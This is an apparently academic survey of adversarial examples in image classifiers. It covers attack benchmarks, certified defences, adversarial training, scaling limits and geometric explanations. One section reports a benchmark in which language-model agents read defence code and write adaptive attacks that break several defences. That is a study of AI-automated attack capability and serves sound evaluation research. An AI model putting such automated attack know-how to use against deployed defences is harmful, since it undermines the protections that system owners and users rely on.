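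Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Some of those papers had tried to follow the published guidelines for evaluating defences. AutoAttack is useful partly because it has no settings for users to choose, so they can't weaken it by accident or to favour a defence. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test, and a model that passes may still fail against an attack designed for that model.

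RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack, therefore accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same picture, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. These rules exclude the three kinds of defence that most often make standard attacks fail without adding much robustness. They could also exclude a good defence, which Croce and colleagues accept in exchange for reliable numbers.

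The budgets are also fixed, at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on submitted scores, and AutoAttack raises a warning when its result looks unreliable. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard then shows the lowest accuracy found. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the leaderboard is the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind, though it includes no ordinarily trained models for comparison.

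### A defence from 2024

These problems persisted after the defences of 2018 and 2020, as a more recent case shows. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a classifier that receives several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions. It also makes predictions from the network's intermediate layers and combines them so that one badly fooled layer can't decide the outcome. The design was meant to force a perturbation to work at every resolution and depth at once.

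They reported about 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and just under 50% on the 100-class version, CIFAR-100, under AutoAttack at 8/255. These figures were close to or above the best at the time, and the main version of the model did not use adversarial training. More intuitively, perturbations computed against the model looked to people like the target class, whereas those for ordinary networks look like noise. This suggested that the model had learned to classify images more as people do.

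Zhang and colleagues replied later that year in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They found that the defense's randomness and its method of combining predictions had caused severe gradient masking. Using standard adaptive techniques, they cut robust accuracy to below 15% on both datasets at the same budget.

RobustBench's rules would have excluded this model because of its randomness, which was indeed a weakness. The perturbations' resemblance to the target class was poor evidence of robustness, because a gradient can point towards something recognisable even when much smaller changes also alter the label.

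In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigour. They think the problem is still worth studying because an ℓ∞ limit and an accuracy score at least make progress measurable.

### Can language models do the attacking?

Good evaluations will remain scarce if adaptive attacks need an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents, which can write and run code, could do the expert's work. An agent receives the code of a defence and has to produce adversarial images that defeat it. One part of the benchmark uses exercises from a course on evaluating robustness, whose instructors rewrote known defences to be short and easy to read. The other part uses the original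 research code.

In the version published at ICML 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Results on the exercises were also a poor guide to how models compared on real defences. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%.

In the first preprint of the same paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported lower figures, 75% for the best agent on exercises and 21% for the best on real code. They used 24 exercises and 51 real implementations. They counted a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its clean accuracy. This standard is fairly lenient, because a model that drops from 90% to 44% counts as broken even if its inventors claimed only 50%.

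The preprint also shows where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. Its one-step attack worked on 13 and its iterative attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary programming. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Masked gradients were also an obstacle, and the agents never found the right fix when the gradient pointed in a useless direction.

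Attacks on some of the defences had already been published, so the models could have seen them in training. This probably did not inflate the scores much, because giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much better at programming, so 37% is probably too low for current agents. Even 37% is some evidence that adaptive attacks can be automated, at least against defences with familiar flaws.

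### Proof by adding noise

A proof of robustness covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, so defenders don't have to keep responding to new ones. The most widely applicable method for large networks is randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify a picture, g makes many copies with random noise added, uses f to label each copy, and outputs the most common label. The noise in each colour value is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

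Suppose f labels a share pA of the noisy copies "cat" and at most a share pB with any other single label. Then g's label stays "cat" for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

The proof depends on the overlap between two clouds of noise. When the attacker moves the picture by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but most of the new cloud still overlaps the old one, so the share of "cat" labels can fall only so far. In the worst case, every point labelled "cat" lies on the side of the cloud that the attacker is moving away from, and the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.3 cannot reduce the share below 75%. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's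 share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). R is the perturbation length at which these two bounds are equal.

This argument does not depend on the internal structure of f, so it works for a network of any size or design. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

That is a modest guarantee against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture change by the same amount, a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.64 alters each value by only 0.64/√3,072, or about 3/255. The usual budget of 8/255 corresponds to a length of 1.74. To guarantee robustness up to that length with the same σ, f would have to label about 99.97% of the noisy copies correctly.

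More noise increases R for a given pA, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify, which lowers pA. A σ of 0.5 is already half the range from black to white. Clean accuracy also falls, because g classifies every picture through the noise.

The guarantee is also statistical. Nobody can compute pA exactly, so the evaluator estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which makes smoothing slow, and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. The number of samples also caps the provable radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on pA is about 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

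### Proof by propagating bounds

Bound propagation is deterministic. It starts with the range each colour value can take within the budget and works out, layer by layer, the range each neuron's output can take.

For example, a neuron might compute 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 and output the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 0.4, the result is 0.3. A perturbation budget of 0.1, chosen large to keep the arithmetic easy, lets x₁ range from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5. The lowest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.2, and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The neuron's output therefore lies between 0 and 0.8. These limits become the input ranges for the next layer, and so on to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

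The ranges are always valid but often much too wide, because the method doesn't track how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both output x₁, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always zero, but the method uses only the two separate ranges, so it computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2. In a deep network, such errors accumulate until the final ranges are too wide to be useful.

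Better versions keep a formula for each neuron in terms of the original picture. Both neurons in the example then have the formula x₁, so their difference is exactly zero. The step that replaces negative results with zero is harder to handle because its graph has a kink. For the first neuron, whose result z lies between −0.2 and 0.8, the method replaces the kinked graph with a band between two straight lines, 0 below and 0.8z + 0.16 above. This introduces a smaller error.

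A verifier can remove that error by treating z < 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, because the neuron is linear within each. But 20 such neurons give about a million combinations, and a large network has many thousands of these neurons. Verifiers therefore split only some neurons and stop when they reach a time limit. Researchers can also train the network to keep its ranges narrow, which makes proofs much easier but usually lowers clean accuracy.

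### How much has been proven

For ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, the best deterministic methods published by 2023 proved robustness for a little over 60% of test images at 2/255 and about 40% at 8/255. Mahmood and colleagues cite a leading defence that keeps 70.69% accuracy under white-box attack, and such results usually refer to 8/255. The 40% and 70.69% figures come from different networks, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the robustness of either one. A network trained for provability may be less robust than one trained against attacks, and the more robust network may be impossible to certify with current methods.

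On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test pictures for ℓ2 changes up to 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) raised this to 71% by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise, before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Neither network needed special training, which suggests that much of the earlier loss came from using one network both to remove the noise and to recognise the picture.

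A proof with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of about 128 steps to a single colour value. But if the attacker changes all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 picture equally, the proof covers only about a third of a step in each. Values in an 8-bit image can change only in whole steps, so the proof does not cover changing every value by even one step.

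## Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

Adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks better than any other defence. Throughout training, an attack alters the pictures to fool the network, and the network is trained on the altered pictures with their original labels. The resulting networks resist many small perturbations, but they are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures than networks trained normally.

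### One training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average, over (x, y), of the maximum, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of J(θ, x + δ, y)

In the inner problem, the attacker searches within a fixed budget for the highest loss, and PGD approximates this search. In the outer problem, the defender looks for weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low. One training step on CIFAR-10 typically goes as follows.

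1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each picture, with 10 steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and shift the weights to lower it.

Each training step needs new adversarial examples, because the previous step changed the weights and the old examples may no longer fool the network. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), this makes a step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A single FGSM step takes much less computation than PGD, but *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists "catastrophic overfitting" as a main problem, in which the network suddenly learns to resist the one-step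 attack but nothing stronger.

The linear cat-and-dog classifier from earlier gave a picture of a cat a score of 2, which the worst change at 8/255 lowered to −2.8. At a score of 2 the loss is only 0.13, so ordinary training would hardly adjust the weights for this picture. Adversarial training uses the score of −2.8, where the loss is 2.86, so it adjusts the weights a lot. The attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so smaller weights now reduce the loss. Roughly, a weight helps only if the average cat and the average dog differ by more than 2ε, here 16/255, in the colour value it multiplies.

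### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues (2019) split the errors in a different way. A picture counts against robust accuracy either because the network already gets it wrong, or because the network gets it right but a decision boundary lies within the budget. A network with 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy therefore has 10% of the first kind and 40% of the second. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each:

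J(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

Here f gives the softmax values, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term rewards correct labels on clean pictures. The second penalises any change in the output when the picture changes, whether or not the output was correct.

Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a clean picture of a cat and 0.6 on the altered one, with the rest going to "dog". The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total is about 1.24. Raising β makes the network more robust and usually less accurate on clean pictures, so TRADES lets the defender choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

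On the RobustBench leaderboard, the original TRADES network has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network of the same design. However, much of the gain in robust accuracy may have little to do with TRADES's new loss.

### Robust overfitting

Networks tend to memorise their training pictures during adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD and tested with 20-step PGD. Robust accuracy on the test pictures peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, then falls significantly as training continues. The network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training pictures, but the improvement no longer carries over to new ones.

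The simplest remedy is to use the weights saved when robust accuracy was highest during training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) did this with ordinary adversarial training and reached 53.42% robust accuracy, about the same as TRADES, although their network was somewhat larger.

More data is a better remedy. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers add synthetic ones from image generators. The table gives RobustBench figures for robust accuracy, in per cent, at a perturbation limit of 8/255 for networks with about 11, 36 and 267 million weights.

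| Synthetic pictures | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.14 |
| 1 million | 56.66 | 60.73 | 64.20 |
| 100 million | 58.50 | 63.38 | 66.10 |
| 20 or 50 million, from a better generator | – | 67.31 (20 million) | 70.69 (50 million) |

The rows come from different papers, whose training methods also differ in other ways. But the middle network with 20 million good pictures beats the largest with 100 million from older generators, which suggests that quality matters at least as much as quantity. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this more directly with seven sets of synthetic pictures of different quality, and better pictures gave a lower loss for the same amount of computation. A network they trained on synthetic pictures alone still reached 71.7%.

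Larger networks help partly because adversarial training is a harder task than ordinary training. It has to separate the whole box of permitted changes around each picture, rather than just the single point that represents the picture. A simple boundary that passes between the points may cut through many of the boxes.

### The best results so far

By AutoAttack score, the best CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench* has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. The best ImageNet network, at a perturbation limit of 4/255, has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. Both use MeanSparse, an operator added after adversarial training that replaces internal values close to their average with that average.

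RobustBench lists a stronger attack, APGD combined with BPDA, that cuts the CIFAR-10 figure to 73.10%. This is below the 73.71% of the original network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which doesn't have the MeanSparse operator and now ranks first. Another MeanSparse network fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, also below the 71.07% of its original network. The operator therefore seems to have made the networks harder to attack with standard tools without making them more robust. The ImageNet leader uses the same operator, so its 62.12% may be too high as well.

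The newest entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard date from 2024, and some results claimed elsewhere are higher. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% robust and 91.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Wang replaces the final layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that measures the distance to a typical example of each class. These examples depend partly on the other pictures in the same batch, and small changes can shift them abruptly. Wang concedes that this obscures the gradients, and tests the design with Square Attack and with attacks on two smoother versions of the network. In his tests, the unmodified network scored 74.1%, slightly above its leaderboard score, so the gain is about 2.3 points. Defences of this kind have often failed, so the 76.4% result should not count as a record until the network has been tested with an independent attack.

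The strongest ImageNet result comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), who in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* trained large vision transformers on DataComp-1B, a web collection of over a billion pictures. To save computation, they did most of the training on pictures shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with attacks of only two or three steps. The largest network they released has 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ changes, presumably at the usual 4/255. Its robust accuracy is nearly nine points above that of *VanillaBench*'s leader, although 29 of the 30 ImageNet networks there used no extra data.

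### Attacks the training did not cover

Training a network only on ℓ∞ changes leaves out the much larger changes to single colour values that an ℓ2 budget allows, and the network's leaderboard score is a poor guide to its accuracy on images changed this way.

In the GRS pixel tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes lost nearly all its accuracy. But an ℓ∞-trained ImageNet network did much better than an ordinary one, so some protection can carry over.

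The design of the network also affects how much robustness carries over to kinds of changes not used in training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the first layer of vision transformers, which cuts the picture into patches, with a few convolutional layers. This improved robustness to the ℓ∞ changes used in training, and to unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes even more. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.) The large network trained on web pictures has 70.4% robust accuracy under ℓ2 changes and 46.7% under ℓ1 changes. Budgets in different norms have no common scale, so the lower ℓ1 figure does not mean that ℓ1 attacks are inherently stronger.

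*Auto-ART* (2026) argues that evaluators should test every model in several norms, since testing in only one can miss its worst failures. Blur, fog and other changes that are not attacks need separate tests, and Croce and colleagues rank models separately for these.

### The cost compared with ordinary networks

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, first against the best ordinary model of any kind and then against an ordinary model of similar design.

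| Test | Best ordinary model | Similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Comparing adversarially trained models with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the ordinary model may also have a better design and more data. Comparing each model with an ordinary one of the same design is fairer, but 94 of the 184 matches use a substitute. For instance, *VanillaBench* found no published clean accuracy for WideResNet-70-16 and used the 95.34% of WideResNet-40-8. This is lower than the 96.0% it uses for WideResNet-28-10, a much smaller network than WideResNet-70-16, so the substitute probably makes the loss look too small.

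Even when a robust network and an ordinary one have exactly the same design, their training differs. Many of the robust networks were trained on millions of synthetic pictures, while the ordinary accuracies come from published papers and public collections of networks. The choice of ordinary network for comparison can matter as much as the training. The best robust WideResNet-28-10 in the synthetic-data table has 92.44% clean accuracy, which is 3.6 points below *VanillaBench*'s reference but only 2.3 below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, which has 94.78%. The averages also include old and unusual models, including one with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

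Training the same networks with and without adversarial training is a cleaner test. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this on ImageNet with three sizes of XCiT, a vision transformer. With ordinary training, the networks' accuracy was 80.36% to 82.65%, and adversarial training lowered it by about 10 points. That is close to the average drop of 8.5 points in *VanillaBench*, so *VanillaBench*'s ImageNet figure is probably about right.

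Defenders can recover some of the lost accuracy by combining networks. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### An example where the two goals conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) presents an artificial problem in which no training method can avoid the trade-off. Each input has two kinds of feature and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

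- One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise.
- Many weak features each follow a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, each feature alone predicts the label only 54% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero, and its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. To get the highest clean accuracy, a classifier should rely on the weak features.

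An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.2, can shift the average of the weak features from 0.1y to −0.1y, which reduces their accuracy to 0.13%. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.8 at worst and keeps its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Adversarial training favours this classifier, because the weak features differ too little between the classes to be worth any weight.

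No classifier in this setting can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on 10,000 ordinary inputs. The strong feature is wrong on about 500 of them, and the classifier can make at most 100 errors, so it must follow the weak features on at least 400 of the 500. When the attacker reverses the weak features on the other 9,500 inputs, they look exactly like those 500 but have the opposite labels. The classifier therefore still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, which now gives the wrong answer, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error is δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p).

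The trade-off is inherent only in data of this kind, though *VanillaBench* cites this analysis as showing that it is inherent in general. If the strong feature were right 99.9% of the time, using it alone would sacrifice almost no accuracy. In real data, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the closest CIFAR-10 pictures with different labels are about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞. Boxes of radius 8/255 around pictures with different labels therefore never overlap, so some classifier could label every training picture and its whole box correctly. This does not mean that training can find such a classifier, or that it would do well on new pictures.

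Some of the loss in accuracy may also come from the training method. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, looked at CIFAR-10 pictures so close to a decision boundary that a change of 0.8/255 could change their predicted label. Shrinking the perturbations for these pictures during training hardly affected the final robustness of a ResNet-18, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Shrinking them for the other pictures seriously reduced robustness.

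The loss of accuracy also depends on how robustness is defined. In the example, an attacked input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features average −0.1 still counts as +1, although an ordinary input with those features would have the label −1 with odds of over three million to one. Pang and colleagues (2022) argue that the network should match the correct label probabilities for the altered picture, rather than give the original label everywhere in the box, as the usual definition requires. This answers the theoretical objection, but nobody knows those probabilities for real pictures, and the practical gain so far is small. Their WideResNet-70-16, trained with a million synthetic pictures, has 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy, compared with 88.54% and 64.20% for an earlier network with the same design and number of synthetic pictures.

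### Scaling up

If larger networks and more pictures help, enough of both might solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. With perfect synthetic pictures, the main one is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains however large they become.

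The formulas suggest that network size (N) and training-set size (D) should grow at about the same rate, so four times the computation should be used to train a network twice as large on twice as many pictures. By this standard, the previous record-holder was too large for its training set. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same computation on more pictures, beat it by 71.59% to 70.69%. A larger run produced the 73.71% network that now leads RobustBench.

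The same formulas predict a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic pictures. Approaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors. Their best network needed just over 10²¹ operations. The prediction extends the formulas far beyond the data and covers only one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could change both the ceiling and the computation needed to approach it.

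### Pictures that fool people too

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the test was partly responsible for the ceiling on robust accuracy. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these altered pictures, and the three people then labelled the originals.

On average, the people classified about 64% of the altered pictures correctly, 25 percentage points less than for the originals. Assuming they would have been right about every picture the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

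The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four testers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the testers chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced something that looked like another object, such as a different animal. The rest showed no clear object.

These results weaken the assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the correct label unchanged. The assumption failed for about 7% of the test set, and the benchmark counted all of those pictures as errors by the network. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Most of the network's errors were still real, since 1,902 of the 2,629 misclassified pictures remained recognisable.

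The test was small, and the testers were not independent. People also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of these tiny pictures, so the attack did not cause every error. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might fool them more often.

The problem is likely to grow as networks improve. Perturbations against ordinary networks mostly look like noise, but a robust network resists noise, so a successful attack has to make the picture look more like the wrong class. Discarding the 727 pictures is only a partial fix, because an attack on a different network would spoil different ones. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce invalid pictures. If so, adversarial training sometimes trains a network to label a picture "horse" when people can no longer see a horse in it, which may account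 for some of the lost clean accuracy.

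## Explanations from high-dimensional geometry and limited data

Adversarial training makes networks less vulnerable but does not remove the weakness. An explanation of it has to fit several findings.

- Nearly every trained network has adversarial examples, whatever its design.
- The changes are tiny, yet random noise of the same size rarely causes errors.
- A perturbation made for one network often fools others.
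- The same perturbations rarely fool people.

The comparison with people is the least certain of these. Nobody can compute gradients for the human visual system, so there may be tiny changes to images that would fool people but that no one knows how to find.

### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. In the linear cat-and-dog classifier described earlier, thousands of small changes, each matched to the sign of its weight, added up to a large change in the score. Deep networks aren't linear as a whole, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence, since that attack treats the loss as linear. But any smooth function is almost linear over a short enough distance, so FGSM could work whatever the reason for a network's steep slopes.

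Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, doubt that having many input dimensions is enough to make a classifier vulnerable. The attacker's effect on the classifier's score grows with the number of dimensions, but so can the score itself. To test this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and making either one misclassify 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel. Having 51 times as many pixels therefore gave the attacker no advantage.

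Enlarging an image adds pixels but almost no information, which is why the score grew as fast as the attacker's effect on it. If the extra pixels carried separate signals that partly cancelled, the score would grow more slowly than that effect. The linear argument therefore depends on the data as well as on the number of inputs.

Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is solid black or solid white. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would find that picture ambiguous too.

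The perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are easy to see and look roughly like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet look like noise.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the training data barely constrain the decision boundary in the many directions in which real pictures hardly vary, so the boundary can tilt until it passes very close to the pictures.

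Suppose each picture has two values, u and v. Cats have u = −1, dogs have u = 1, and v is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of u labels every picture correctly, and each picture is 1 unit from the boundary. A classifier that uses the sign of u + 10v gives the same labels, but its boundary is only about 0.1 units from each picture. An attacker can cross it mainly by changing v, which is 0 in every real picture.

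The result is similar if v varies slightly. Tanay and Griffin calculate that if the data follow bell curves with a variance of 1 in one direction and one-millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels.

In their experiments, linear classifiers tilted like this when they overfitted. When the penalty on large weights was too small, the classifiers used low-variance directions to fit individual training pictures. A suitable penalty removed the strongest adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, did not make deep networks significantly less vulnerable. Adversarial training does help, and *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it works by removing the tilt.

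### Concentration of measure

Some researchers have tried to prove that adversarial examples exist for any classifier. Their proofs rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all points lie very close to any region that contains at least half of the probability.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task with two classes. Points in one class lie on a sphere of radius 1, and points in the other lie on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point there to the nearest error is at most about

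Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as in randomised smoothing. With 500 dimensions and 99% accuracy, the limit is about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23.

The limit is so low because each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√n. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the "equator", whichever direction is chosen as north. A classifier's errors are as far as possible from other points when they fill a cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the sphere extends down to a height of about 0.10, which is close to the equator and therefore to most of the points.

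Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million random test points. A version of PGD that stayed on the sphere then found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For networks of three different designs, the distances to the nearest errors were all close to the theoretical limit.

A classifier can do this task perfectly by checking whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre. One of the three designs learned a perfect solution with unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that needs only a modest amount of data, and *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that an idealised network with the right symmetry built in has no adversarial examples on the spheres. The theorem therefore makes vulnerability unavoidable only for classifiers that still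 make some errors.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers perfect classifiers too. They consider all possible images with n colour values between 0 and 1. If the classifier gives a class's label to no more than half of these images, then a random picture from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

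1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, relative to the density it would have if spread evenly over all possible images. For a class of random noise, U is 1, and the formula gives 99.3% at ε = 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each colour value by less than 5/255. For real photographs, the percentage depends on how large U is.

### Are photographs spread out enough?

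Suppose a class of CIFAR-10 pictures fills a box that covers half of the range in each of the 3,072 dimensions. The box then contains one part in 2³⁰⁷² of all possible images, so U is 2³⁰⁷². The formula gives a negative probability, which is uninformative, until ε reaches about 26. A change of that length, spread evenly, would move each colour value by nearly half of its range.

Real classes seem to be at least this compact. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated the volume of the smallest box around each class in three image collections, after rotating the box to fit the data. For one collection, of vegetable seeds, the average side of the box was about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 by 96. At the perturbation sizes that fooled their networks, Shafahi and colleagues' formula gave no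 information. (The formula above includes their correction of a misprint in the original.)

The volume estimates are rough, because each seed class had only 300 original images and the researchers made 100 altered copies of each image to have enough for the calculation. But the formula falls short by a factor of about 2,000 in the exponent, so moderate errors in the volumes would not explain the gap.

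Compact classes make a robust classifier possible but do not guarantee one. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, Pal and colleagues proved that adversarial examples can be avoided only if at least one class is compact in this sense, and that they can be avoided if the classes are also well separated. Nobody has been able to test properly whether classes of real photographs are well separated.

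*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the related objection that natural images might all lie near the centre of a high-dimensional region, even though concentration places most of the region's points near its edge. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a region containing 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than the data required.

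Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the data distribution matters more than the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 pictures and MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 have similar numbers of values (3,072 and 3,136), but the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues think this is because CIFAR-10 classes are more varied and so more spread out. They also proved that enlarging MNIST by repeating each pixel does not change the best possible robustness, provided the allowed change grows with the picture. Ordinary networks still became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to weaknesses in training.

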